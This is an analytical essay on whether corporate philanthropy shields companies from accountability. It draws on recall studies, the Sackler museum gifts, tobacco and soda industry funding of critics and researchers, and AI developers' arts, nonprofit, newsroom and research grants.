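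*CSR as Reputation Insurance* (Minor and Morgan, 2011) examines 184 product recalls by large American companies from 1991 to 2006. It uses KLD's ratings to sort the companies by whether they did conspicuous good and whether they did harm.

| Company's record before the recall | Recalls | Average change in share value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no harm | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97% |
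| Neither | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63% |
| Harm, no good | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86% |
| Both good and harm | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97% |

Companies that did both good and harm lost the most. For a company worth $20 billion, the average loss was about $500 million, compared with $180 million for one that did harm without also doing good. Minor and Morgan conclude that investors see a harmful company's good works as an attempt to cover up the harm.

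The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The group that did both contains only 27 recalls, and their results vary widely. The two harmful groups differ by 1.6 percentage points, but the figures in the table imply a standard error of about 1.8 points for that difference, so it could easily be chance. The data show no sign that charity protects a harmful company, but they do not establish that charity makes its position worse.

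Minor (2015), in *The Value of Corporate Citizenship*, extended the recall data to 2012 and separated ratings of a company's products, including quality control and honest marketing, from ratings of its community relations, including charitable giving and staff volunteering. Companies with high product ratings kept about 2.5% to 3.2% more of their value after a recall than companies with low ratings, or close to $1 billion for an average company in the sample. High community ratings gave no measurable protection.

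Companies with high community ratings also had recalls more often, even after Minor controlled for their size and industry. He explains this as in the invented example: managers who feel protected take less care. But his data don't measure care directly, and a company with a valuable consumer brand might both give more to its community and recall products more readily.

The findings of Godfrey and Minor conflict on whether charity unrelated to the harm protects the donor. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen studied lawsuits and regulatory actions, in which an accuser has to argue that the company did wrong. Minor studied recalls, in which the company has usually admitted a fault. Charity may help more when blame is still in dispute, though neither study tested this. If so, it could help an AI developer when people disagree about whether a chatbot caused a suicide, but do little for one whose model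 has plainly failed.

Any protection may also be short-lived. HEC Paris, summarising a 2017 study by Shiu and Yang, reports that this protection quickly disappears after further bad news. An AI developer facing several lawsuits at once may already have lost any protection its gifts gave it.

### Customers and suspicious motives

Most people who use an AI model never read about its developer's fines or share price. Their opinion of the developer depends partly on how well they think the product works, and charity can influence that. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Chernev and Blair, 2015) describes four experiments in which people tried or inspected a product after learning about its maker. The products were wine, a hair-loss treatment, a tooth whitener and software for sharpening images. People judged the product to work better when the company gave to charity, even though the charity had nothing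 to do with the product and they could see or taste the result. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a general impression influences a specific judgment.

In a survey of 44 senior managers by Chernev and Blair, 86% thought that a company's good works would not change how people judged its products' performance. In an interview with Kellogg Insight (2015), Chernev suggested that good works would improve these judgments most for products whose value is uncertain. A chatbot that gives medical or legal advice seems to fit, since most users cannot check the answer. If a developer's philanthropy led people to trust such answers more than they should, it would make the product slightly more dangerous. No one appears to have tested this with an AI model.

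The halo shrank when people thought the company was acting out of self-interest. In a 2006 study of companies with bad reputations, Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz found that giving improved a company's image when people believed its motives were sincere, had no effect when they were unsure, and harmed its image when they thought the motives insincere. People were more suspicious when the cause was closely tied to the company's business, particularly if they heard about the gift from the company. A company could prevent the backlash by spending more on the cause than on advertising its support.

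This gives a company that cares mainly about its image a perverse incentive to fund causes unrelated to the harm its product may cause. If a chatbot maker funds care for suicidal teenagers, the funding might do some good as a functional substitute because it addresses a harm the product may cause, but people are likely to suspect the company's motives. If the company pays for a concert series instead, it avoids that suspicion but does nothing about the harm.

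### Workers who feel licensed

A company's charity can also make its own workers more likely to cheat it. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) hired more than 3,000 people for short online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The experiments used donations to UNICEF, according to Chicago Booth. When the employer introduced corporate social responsibility, 20% more workers cheated by shirking their main task. The 2021 journal version, which reports on more than 1,500 workers, puts the increase at 24%.

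List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good or being associated with it. The 20% and 24% figures are increases in the number of people who misbehaved, not shares of the workforce.

Other experiments suggest that the result depends on the setting. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, asked full-time American workers how they would behave, and those who imagined a socially responsible employer were less inclined to lie to it. Such answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior, because few people admit that they intend to cheat. Cassar and Meier (2018), in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, found in an experiment with about 3,000 workers that charitable incentives backfired when workers thought the company was using them to increase its profits.

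Results from these jobs are weak evidence of how people would behave in an AI laboratory. A researcher with a salary, shares and a professional reputation has more to lose by cutting corners than someone doing an online task for a stranger, and the misconduct in List and Momeni's experiment harmed the employer, not the public. Still, the risk deserves a test at a company like Anthropic, where many of the staff give away shares. An engineer who has just given a fortune to charity might feel freer to skip a tedious safety check, or might take more care because the company seems worth protecting. The existing experiments do not show which is more likely.

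### The Sackler name

An arts sponsor wants to be associated with an institution that people already trust, which is a more specific benefit than general goodwill. A museum's visitors have chosen to be there and most of them like it, so they see the sponsor's name in a favorable setting. The museum gets money for exhibitions, repairs and staff, which ticket sales seldom cover.

The Sackler family's gifts show how long such an association can last. The brothers Arthur, Mortimer and Raymond Sackler paid for a wing of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York that opened in 1978. In 1996 Purdue Pharma, which the families of Mortimer and Raymond owned, launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Purdue marketed it aggressively and played down the risk of addiction. In 2007 a company affiliated with Purdue pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug, and the company and three executives agreed to pay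 more than $600 million.

Arts institutions continued to welcome the Sackler family after the guilty plea. The Serpentine Sackler Gallery opened in London in 2013, and the Victoria and Albert Museum opened its Sackler Courtyard in 2017. Many visitors knew the name from museums but did not know of its connection to OxyContin, because the drug carried Purdue's name.

That separation broke down in October 2017, when articles in *The New Yorker* and *Esquire* traced the Sackler family's fortune to OxyContin. The photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to the drug, founded a protest group, and in March 2018 its members threw pill bottles into the pool in the Met's Sackler Wing. Early in 2019, court filings by the Massachusetts attorney general exposed family members' role in running the company. Goldin said she would refuse a retrospective at London's National Portrait Gallery if it accepted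 a £1 million Sackler gift. In March the gallery and the family's trust abandoned the gift, and within days the Tate galleries and the Guggenheim Museum said they would take no more Sackler money. The Louvre removed the Sackler name that July, and the Met removed it from seven exhibition spaces in December 2021.

Legal punishment in 2007 did not make the museums act. They acted once journalists had linked the family's name to the drug and an artist the museums needed had made the money harder to accept. By then the gifts had become a liability, because people could protest at any wall that carried the name.

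It is much harder to say whether the gifts led to any leniency. Prosecutors charged no member of the family in 2007, but the strength of the evidence and of Purdue's lawyers could explain that, and there is no similar family that didn't fund museum wings to compare them with. The parallel with AI developers is also loose. OpenAI and Anthropic make their products under their own names, so they cannot keep a donor's reputation separate from a product's for twenty years, and critics can object to their gifts from the first day.

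### Artists and AI money

The arts groups in OpenAI's 2026 community fund are much smaller than the Met. Their grants are unrestricted, and most of their plans are modest. The August Wilson African American Cultural Center in Pennsylvania wants to use AI for administration so its staff can spend more time on artists and community programmes. The Nashville Jazz Workshop hopes to try an AI "listening companion" to help newcomers discover jazz. Many arts applicants told the OpenAI Foundation they wanted help finding donors, understanding their audiences or running the office.

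These are the recipients' reasons as reported by the donor, but they are plausible. A small arts group has little reason to refuse a grant it can spend as it likes. OpenAI gains a connection with institutions that local people trust. An average grant from the fund is too small to get a wing of a building named after the donor, but it could still win the loyalty of a small theatre's staff and audience.

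Anthropic's support for Blender, a free 3D graphics program popular with artists, caused more trouble. In April 2026 the Blender Foundation announced that Anthropic would become a Corporate Patron of its development fund, at €240,000 a year. The foundation said the money would support core features such as the interface that lets outside developers extend the program. Francesco Siddi, who chairs the foundation and runs Blender, welcomed the gift because it would help the team "keep pursuing projects independently" (Thacker, 2026).

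The Blender Foundation's *Funding Policy* gives donors no power over the project's direction and aims for a balance between individual and corporate money. That did not satisfy users who see generative AI as a threat to their work. *Anthropic’s patronage of Blender downgraded to one-off donation* (Thacker, 2026) reports responses ranging from "this is a smart move" to "I will never donate to you again". Blender relies partly on small donors, so it could have lost substantial income if many of them had stopped giving.

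On 1 May Siddi (2026), in *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies*, apologised for not consulting contributors first. The foundation would take Anthropic's money as a single donation instead of a membership, and Anthropic supported the change. Siddi said he saw no difference between Anthropic and the fund's other large corporate donors, but respected those who did. He explained that a membership, with a logo on display and a contact at the company, could count as a relationship, whereas a donation required no agreement. Anthropic's logo came off the fund's website.

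After the change, Blender still received money for its work, but Anthropic's name was no longer on continuing display beside a tool that artists trust. If Anthropic mainly wanted better software, it lost little, and its agreement to the change is consistent with that motive. A company that wanted publicity might also have agreed, because a public quarrel with artists would have been worse. For an arts body that needs money but worries about its reputation, accepting a donation without advertising it is a sensible compromise, provided that it still discloses the donor.

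The dispute over Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is often grouped with sponsorship, but it concerned unpaid work. OpenAI had given about 300 artists free access before the public release. On 26 November 2024, some of them published a way for anyone to use the tool, along with an open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS* (Elwes, Akten and colleagues). They had joined as early testers, "red teamers" (people who probe a product for faults) and creative partners, but now believed that OpenAI was luring them into "art washing", or using artists to persuade the world that Sora was good for art.

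The artists who leaked OpenAI's Sora video tool objected to the terms of testing it. Hundreds of artists tested it without pay, a few could win a screening of their films, and OpenAI had to approve every video before anyone shared it. The signatories said they did not oppose AI as an artistic tool. OpenAI shut off access after about three hours. A spokesperson told Goldman (2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*) that taking part was voluntary, artists had no obligation to give feedback, and the company would continue to support them through grants and events.

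The most serious complaint was about the approval rule. Artists who can publish only what the company has approved cannot show the public where the product fails, so their work becomes advertising selected by the company. OpenAI's later community grants have no such rule.

No study appears to have measured whether AI developers' arts funding changes public trust in them or how strictly authorities enforce the law against them. The effect on trust would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could tell a random half of a survey sample about a developer's arts grants, then ask everyone how much they trust its models and what penalty it should pay for a described failure. The effect on enforcement would take much longer to study, because Hong and colleagues needed nearly three decades of settlements to collect 131 cases, and AI developers have so far faced few penalties to compare.

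## Funding the organisations that might criticise

Much of the criticism of companies comes from charities, campaign groups and newspapers, most of which are short of money. A company can therefore fund organisations that might otherwise criticise it. If a grant makes one of them quieter, it becomes a political substitute for accountability. *Hall of Mirrors* counts the comments that grantees sent to regulators, but silence is hard to study because nobody can count the comments a grantee decided not to send.

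### Four routes from a grant to silence

Suppose a chatbot maker gives $200,000 to a parents' group that has campaigned for rules on chatbots. The grant contract might forbid the group to criticise the donor. Even without such a clause, the group's director might soften a press release because she hopes for another grant next year. Or the company may have chosen this group because its criticism was already mild. The grant would then not change what the group says, but it would leave harsher groups with less money by comparison. The group's two policy staff might also spend the year running workshops the grant pays for, leaving them no time to write to legislators.

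| Route | Evidence that would reveal it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The grant agreement, especially clauses on publicity and publication | Standard wording that the donor never enforces |
| Self-censorship | Internal emails and drafts, or criticism that falls before a renewal decision and recovers once the money ends | The group changed its priorities for its own reasons |
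| Selection of mild grantees | Past public statements of successful and rejected applicants | Harsh critics did not apply |
| Absorbed staff time | Staff hours and campaign output before and after the grant | The campaign had already ended |

Generous grant terms solve only part of the problem. An unrestricted grant does not forbid criticism, and it lets staff choose what to work on. But it may make self-censorship worse, because charities least want to lose money they can spend on anything. Generous terms also do not correct bias in which charities the donor chooses. If a donor funded only mild critics, each could truthfully say that the donor had asked for nothing.

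A restrictive contract is the easiest form of funder influence to prove, because one document is enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Philip Morris Funds University Research* describes an agreement that gave the tobacco company control over publication at Virginia Commonwealth University, contrary to the university's own guidelines. Proving other forms of influence usually requires many documents, or a comparison with organisations that received no money.

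### What Philip Morris wanted from its grantees

The tobacco industry provides the best evidence of donors' intentions, because lawsuits forced companies to release millions of internal documents. In *Corporate philanthropy, lobbying, and public health policy*, Tesler and Malone (2008) used these documents to study donations made under PM21, Philip Morris's campaign to repair its image. The company explicitly tied its charity to its government affairs work and used donations to lobby against public health policies. Tesler and Malone conclude that this divided the public health field, because grantees became "stakeholders" who stood to lose if the company did badly.

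*Corporate Philanthropy, Political Influence, and Health Policy* (Fooks and Gilmore, 2013) reports that when Russian charities heard the government might ban tobacco donations, they sharply criticised the idea because they feared for the income of unfashionable causes such as care for the elderly. Their worry was reasonable, and they would not have needed a tobacco company to ask them to voice it.

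Philip Morris also kept track of its grantees' politics. Babcock (1992), in *Philip Morris Donations Target Minority Groups*, reported on memos that an anti-smoking campaigner had obtained and that the company said it could not verify. A 24-page list of the groups it supported in 1988 included 115 black organisations, 21 Hispanic ones and nine women's groups. Comments on the list identified new groups to cultivate and noted that others had voted down resolutions for higher taxes on tobacco, beer and wine. One writer said of charities in Louisiana, "We give where there is political benefit." The memos are good evidence of how the company chose its grantees, but weaker evidence that grants changed anyone's mind, because taxes on cigarettes and beer fall heavily on poor people and a group that represents them might oppose such taxes anyway.

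The industry's grants to fire departments come closer to buying off an opponent. Cigarettes start house fires, so firefighters were natural supporters of a law requiring cigarettes that go out by themselves. SourceWatch's *Corporate philanthropy* quotes a Philip Morris employee, Alan Miller, who told a company conference in 1984 that years of help had turned this potential enemy into an ally. In 1989 someone at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, wrote "support for hostiles = inoculation" on a memo about the programme. The intention is clear, but the effect is less certain, because Miller was describing his own side's success to colleagues and may have exaggerated it. The firefighters' testimony on particular bills would be better evidence.

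In 1995 Philip Morris began Project Sunrise, a more systematic plan to build relationships with "moderate" anti-smoking groups and make the others look extreme. In 1998 the national office of 4-H, a youth organisation, accepted the company's money for an anti-smoking programme, but many state and local clubs refused after campaigners objected. A group that accepts a grant can therefore lose some of its allies, which gives other groups a reason to avoid such funding.

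It is unclear how far other companies shared these aims. Fooks and Gilmore studied 459 documents from British American Tobacco and found no clear case of a donation meant to weaken an opposing group, though they found several other political uses of charity. The company's guidance stressed keeping political motives for donations out of public view, so some evidence may be missing. Fooks and Gilmore also caution that such documents seldom show the outcome of a company's political efforts.

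When New York City was considering a smoking bill in 1994, Philip Morris, which then had its headquarters in the city, called arts institutions it had supported and asked them to speak in its favour to Peter Vallone, the Speaker of the City Council. According to Tobacco Tactics' *CSR*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times, the council eased some parts of the bill after pressure from cultural groups and tobacco lobbyists. But according to The Independent, the law that Mayor Rudy Giuliani signed was one of the toughest anti-smoking laws in the country. It banned smoking in workplaces and in restaurants with more than 30 seats.

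The arts groups' influence was therefore marginal at best, and some of the concessions may have resulted more from the company's hints that it would leave the city. A museum was also unlikely to campaign against smoking, so Philip Morris was calling in a favour rather than silencing a critic. A company can call in a favour years after a grant without having written anything into the contract.

When medical schools considered selling their tobacco shares, the company alternately offered research money and explicitly threatened to withdraw it, according to a study summarised by UCSF (2004). Johns Hopkins sold its shares anyway, while Yale kept them. Two universities are too few to show much about how well such threats work, but the Johns Hopkins sale shows that an institution can resist one.

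### Soda companies and health charities

In *Sponsorship of National Health Organizations by Two Major Soda Companies*, Aaron and Siegel (2017) compiled the first systematic list of American health organisations that took money from Coca-Cola or PepsiCo. They found 94 sponsored by Coca-Cola and 13 by PepsiCo. The American Diabetes Association was among the recipients. According to Corporations and Health Watch's summary of the study, *Sponsorship of National Health Organizations by Two Major Soda Companies* (2016), the companies also lobbied against 29 public health bills and opposed public health measures in 97% of cases.

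These figures make it hard to believe that the sponsorship reflected a general concern for public health. But the study covers only the companies' behaviour. Aaron suggested in Boston University's *Probing Soda Company Sponsorship of Health Groups* that sponsorship can neutralise opposition by making groups feel indebted to the sponsor and dependent on its money. To test that, researchers would need to know what the health groups did about the 29 bills, and whether similar groups without soda money did more. They would also have to work without internal company documents like those that exposed Philip Morris, because, as *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* notes, there is no comparable store of them for soda companies.

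The gap between Coca-Cola's 94 organisations and PepsiCo's 13 is probably misleading too, because Coca-Cola had begun to publish its sponsorships and PepsiCo had not. Coca-Cola did so after critics rebuked it for secretly funding a research group that played down diet as a cause of obesity. Ranking AI developers by the number of critics they fund could be misleading for the same reason, since the OpenAI Foundation has to disclose more than Anthropic's planned fund would.

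Save the Children left an advocacy coalition after receiving corporate support, and critics suspected a connection. The charity replied, in BeverageDaily's *Big soda sponsoring US health organizations is a conflict of interest* (2016), that it had chosen to concentrate on early childhood education and that the money had nothing to do with its decision. An outsider cannot tell whether this is true, because a charity may change its priorities for good reasons in the same year that it receives a large grant, and the people who made the decision may not know how much the grant influenced them.

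Groups that stopped taking the money would provide a better test. BeverageDaily reported that the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, among others, did not renew their contracts with Coca-Cola at the end of 2015. If sponsorship had restrained them, their willingness to support soda taxes should have increased more afterwards than that of health groups whose funding did not change. The test would still be imperfect, since a group might drop its sponsor because it had already decided to campaign.

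Fooks and Gilmore describe a more suspicious sequence in Philadelphia. Doctors from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia told the city council about the dangers of sugary drinks while it was considering a tax on them. The soft drinks industry's trade association then gave the hospital $10 million. Fooks and Gilmore think this very strongly suggests an attempt to weaken support for the tax. The timing supports this reading, but they do not report whether the doctors stopped speaking out, and Philadelphia adopted a drinks tax in 2016.

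### Eyes on OpenAI and the PICO grant

Eyes on OpenAI is a coalition of more than 60 organisations, including civil rights groups, labour advocates and charitable foundations. It formed when OpenAI was exploring ways to weaken or end its nonprofit's control of the company. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), its members wanted the nonprofit's assets to keep serving the public. Some point to California in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies only after their charitable assets had gone to separately governed foundations. OpenAI's foundation still shares most of its directors with the company.

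In December 2025 one member of the coalition, PICO California, won a $450,000 grant from the OpenAI Foundation. PICO is a network of faith and community groups that organises local campaigns. Its executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities, which bar them from backing election candidates. He added that PICO would stay active in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to give more.

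This is fairly good evidence that the contract did not gag PICO. The application was also light, so the grant probably took little staff time at the start. Self-censorship is harder to rule out, because McKellar spoke only weeks after the award. The grant was large enough to matter. The fund accepted only organisations with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). If PICO met that rule, its $450,000 grant was at least 4.5% of its annual budget.

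The content of PICO's criticism matters as well as the amount. OpenAI can meet a demand for more grants without giving up any control. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, made a complaint that more grants would not answer. She called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. If PICO's public statements shifted over the next few years from who controls the foundation to how much it gives, that would suggest self-censorship, even if PICO issued as many statements as before. McKellar's short comment is not enough to show such a shift.

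PICO's success also weakens the suspicion that OpenAI excluded its critics, but only slightly. About 7% of applicants to the first round won a grant. If 30 members of the coalition had applied, a fund that ignored their politics would have chosen about two of them. Researchers would need the full list of applicants to detect a bias, and even then the numbers would be small.

Most of the other winners were never likely to scrutinise OpenAI. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, and proposed to research two apps, one of which would help young musicians review rehearsals. The public loses no oversight if the orchestra's staff spend their time on apps, but the same project at a civil rights group with two policy staff could displace a campaign.

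Criticism of OpenAI has continued. In *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring agreement, critics complained that only two of the foundation's 11 directors were not also on the company's board. The coalition has some protection against dependence because members such as the San Francisco Foundation are grant makers with their own money, and can keep up the pressure if a poorer member goes quiet.

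### The subpoenas

In the months before the first grants, several of OpenAI's critics received subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents or testimony). NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received them. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, an early donor and co-founder who had challenged its restructuring.

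OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said OpenAI wanted to preserve evidence and find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He singled out Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, as having sided early on with Musk, some of whose arguments Encode had supported in a brief. According to a news report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI's subpoena to Encode asked for documents about any part Musk had played in founding the nonprofit, and for its communications with him and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that no such documents existed.

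The nonprofits, however, thought the demands were far too broad and looked like legal intimidation. Members of Eyes on OpenAI had to search for internal communications about their organising and funding, and some felt the company was insinuating that they worked for Musk. Robert Ross, a former foundation head who had served on OpenAI's nonprofit commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for Encode, which had taken a position in the case. The public also has an interest in knowing whether a rival company finances a campaign group, just as it should know when OpenAI does. The explanation is less convincing for requests about a coalition's general organising, because OpenAI could have asked only about Musk and other competitors. Whatever the motive, a small nonprofit that has to find a lawyer and search its email loses time it could have used for its campaign.

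Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI offered a grant in return for silence or withdrew a subpoena from a group that stopped criticising it. This is an important difference from Philip Morris, which made both offers and threats to the same medical schools. PICO won its grant after other members of its coalition had received subpoenas. But applications to the community fund opened in September 2025 and NBC's report appeared in October, so a charity could have learned within a few weeks that OpenAI was giving money to some nonprofits and demanding documents from others. The charity might have become more cautious without OpenAI intending it. Researchers could use an anonymous survey to ask applicants whether this happened.

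### Money for newsrooms

OpenAI also funds local journalism, mainly to help newsrooms use AI. In September 2026 it promised another $10 million to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. Half is cash and half is credit for OpenAI's products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The programme has placed full-time AI engineers in 11 American news organisations, including The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Baltimore Banner, for two years each. Microsoft matched OpenAI's first contribution but has not decided whether to continue, so OpenAI is paying for the new round alone.

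The credits are useful to newspapers with little to spend on experiments. The Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. But credits are worth less than the same amount of cash, since a newsroom cannot use them to pay a reporter or buy a competitor's product. They probably also cost OpenAI less than their face value. A newsroom that builds its tools around one company's models may find it inconvenient to switch when the credits run out, which would leave it dependent on the company as a customer as well as a recipient of charity.

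Lenfest's role as an intermediary should reduce the risk that OpenAI favours friendly newspapers. Lenfest also will not fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing. Self-censorship is the more plausible danger. Lenfest has encouraged all 11 newsrooms to apply again but expects no more than half to return, so they are competing for OpenAI's money while local newspapers are cutting jobs. An editor might therefore hesitate to run a hostile story about OpenAI. But newspapers have long taken advertising from companies they report on, and many keep their business staff away from news decisions. The fellows are engineers, so a reporter investigating OpenAI may have little to do with them.

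The OpenAI Foundation supports newsrooms separately through its community fund. One grantee, Honolulu Civil Beat, uses AI to make records of Hawaii's legislature easier to search, which should help reporters hold politicians to account. Other grants go to organisations that support many outlets, such as the American Journalism Project and the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 outlets. A reporter at one of those outlets may not know that OpenAI's money has helped her newsroom. She then has no reason to censor herself, but her readers are also less likely to learn of the funding.

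Abu-Fadel's account of the Lenfest programme covers the tools that the fellows built and what newsrooms saved, but not how those newsrooms report on OpenAI, so it can't show whether their coverage is biased. Researchers could compare the funded newsrooms' coverage of OpenAI with that of similar applicants that Lenfest turned down, before and after the awards. However, there are only 11 funded newsrooms, and most are metropolitan papers that may publish few original stories about OpenAI, so a moderate change would be hard to distinguish from chance.

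News agency stories would make a better test. When an agency reports on a lawsuit against OpenAI, every subscribing newspaper receives the same text at about the same time. Researchers could record which papers printed it, how prominently, and whether they mentioned their own funding. They should do the same for stories about Google and Anthropic, because a newsroom that has just hired its first AI engineer may take more interest in AI and print more about all three companies.

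## Research funding and the harms that get studied

Journalists and campaigners often need researchers to establish whether a product does harm, so a company that funds research can affect criticism before anyone makes it. Sponsorship can bias a study's findings or the choice of what to study. Suppose a chatbot maker pays for ten studies of depression. One might follow users for only a week and report that the chatbot is harmless. Or all ten might be sound studies of how a chatbot should comfort a sad user, with none on whether long conversations make depression worse. A careful reviewer could spot the fault in the one-week study but approve all ten studies of comforting without noticing what was missing.

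### Biased answers in drug research

The best evidence on biased answers comes from medicine, where many trials test whether a treatment works. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, too few to show a difference either way.

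Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. Companies may also leave disappointing results unpublished. In an example from Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, seven of 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain were never published (National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023).

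A company can also get favorable results by choosing an easy question to study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of itself. Even a flawless trial of this kind doesn't show whether the drug is better than a competitor's. Some of the favorable results may have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs that already look promising.

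The 1.27 figure should not be applied to AI. Drug trials measure fairly standard outcomes, while studies of chatbots vary widely in what they count as harm, and no comparable review of AI research appears to exist. Such a review would also be harder to do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that journals that publish technology research do not usually require scientists to register a trial in advance, even when it tests a product's effect on health. Without a register, reviewers cannot count the trials that went unpublished.

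### Biased questions

In 2018 Fabbri, Bero and colleagues published a scoping review of 36 studies, across several industries, on how sponsors affect the choice of research questions. Nineteen compared research topics by funder and showed that companies favour questions about products and activities they can sell. Seven used internal company documents to show how industries had steered whole fields towards topics that suited their legal and political positions. In the other ten, researchers described their own experience of industry funding, and most knew that it might affect their priorities.

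Of the research projects that food companies sponsored, for example, 40% dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Exercise matters to health, so each of the exercise projects may have been worth doing. But someone who read only the sponsored research would get a distorted idea of why people become obese.

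Bero told the National Academies workshop that five tobacco companies funded two kinds of project through the industry's Center for Indoor Air Research. The large, peer-reviewed group of projects studied topics such as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air, and none focused on secondhand smoke. The other projects did study secondhand smoke, but without peer review, and the industry used that research in court cases.

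Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction". They also describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes, without interfering in their work. Drug companies funded researchers whose methods made drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective, and the money helped some of them become prominent in the field. The companies did not need researchers to change their opinions or hide results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies do something similar when they support research on how users can avoid sharing falsehoods, which draws attention away from how the companies design their platforms. They argue from well-chosen examples but do not measure how common the practice is.

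The damage from industry funding depends largely on who else is paying for research. If governments fund plenty of research on sugar, a soda company's money for exercise studies simply adds to what people know. In a field with little public money, a company's preferences can determine most of what anyone finds out.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation called itself independent and said it wanted to end smoking. But under its 2018 agreement with the company, it would receive the money only if it focused on "tobacco harm reduction", which largely means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. The company was bringing out a range of such products. The agreement did not cover higher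 taxes or stricter advertising rules, which would reduce tobacco sales in general.

The agreement therefore narrowed the research question before the foundation chose any scientists. The narrower question may still have been worth studying, since the research could save lives if many smokers switched to something much less harmful.

*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) compared more than 700 items by and about the foundation, collected over four years, with a list of strategies companies have used to influence science. It took no position on whether the newer products reduce harm. The papers the foundation funded included all seven kinds of "safe" research on the list. One survey of smokers, for instance, covered smoking after meals or with coffee, but not the effect of advertising or packaging. Other papers blamed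 persistent smoking on a lack of ambition among public health experts.

The three researchers looked for examples of each strategy on a list that two of them had drawn up. Their study shows that the foundation's papers contained such examples, but it does not show how common they were or whether independent papers on e-cigarettes contain fewer. The researchers relied mainly on public documents and made no claim about anyone's intentions.

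The foundation's governing documents are firmer evidence. Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019), in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’*, found several loopholes in its rules on conflicts of interest. They also objected that its purpose and first president came out of a private negotiation that a tobacco company paid for. In 2020, a new version of the funding agreement replaced the promise that the foundation would be "free from influence" with a promise that it would be "free from improper influence", and added that nothing prevented the foundation from exchanging information with the company.

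The foundation struggled to spend its money on science. In *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, Legg, Peeters and colleagues (2019) found from the foundation's tax return that in 2018 it spent $6.46 million on research grants and $7.59 million on communications, and left $47.45 million unspent. They concluded that it mainly served the company's public relations. Their own funding came from a Bloomberg Philanthropies programme that opposes the tobacco industry, and they supported a boycott that contributed to the low grant spending, since a foundation has trouble giving out grants when many researchers refuse to deal with it. The World Health Organization also refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same, as *Public health round-up* reported.

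The company's payments fell to $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2023, when it ended the agreement with a final grant of $122.5 million, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. On these figures, the foundation received a little over $400 million in total, less than half of what the company had promised. The foundation has since changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking.

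The comparison between AI developers and tobacco companies is useful for understanding funding agreements. A donor that writes the research question into the contract can get research that suits it even if independent scientists make every later decision. The two industries differ in other ways. Courts found that American cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades, and public health experts would like people to stop smoking altogether, while few people want everyone to stop using AI.

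### Measuring industry money in AI research

In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla published the Grey Hoodie Project, an early attempt to compare technology companies with tobacco companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that the project found that 59% of papers in leading journals on the ethics and social effects of AI had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. The figure is now several years old, and it cannot show whether those ties changed what the researchers wrote.

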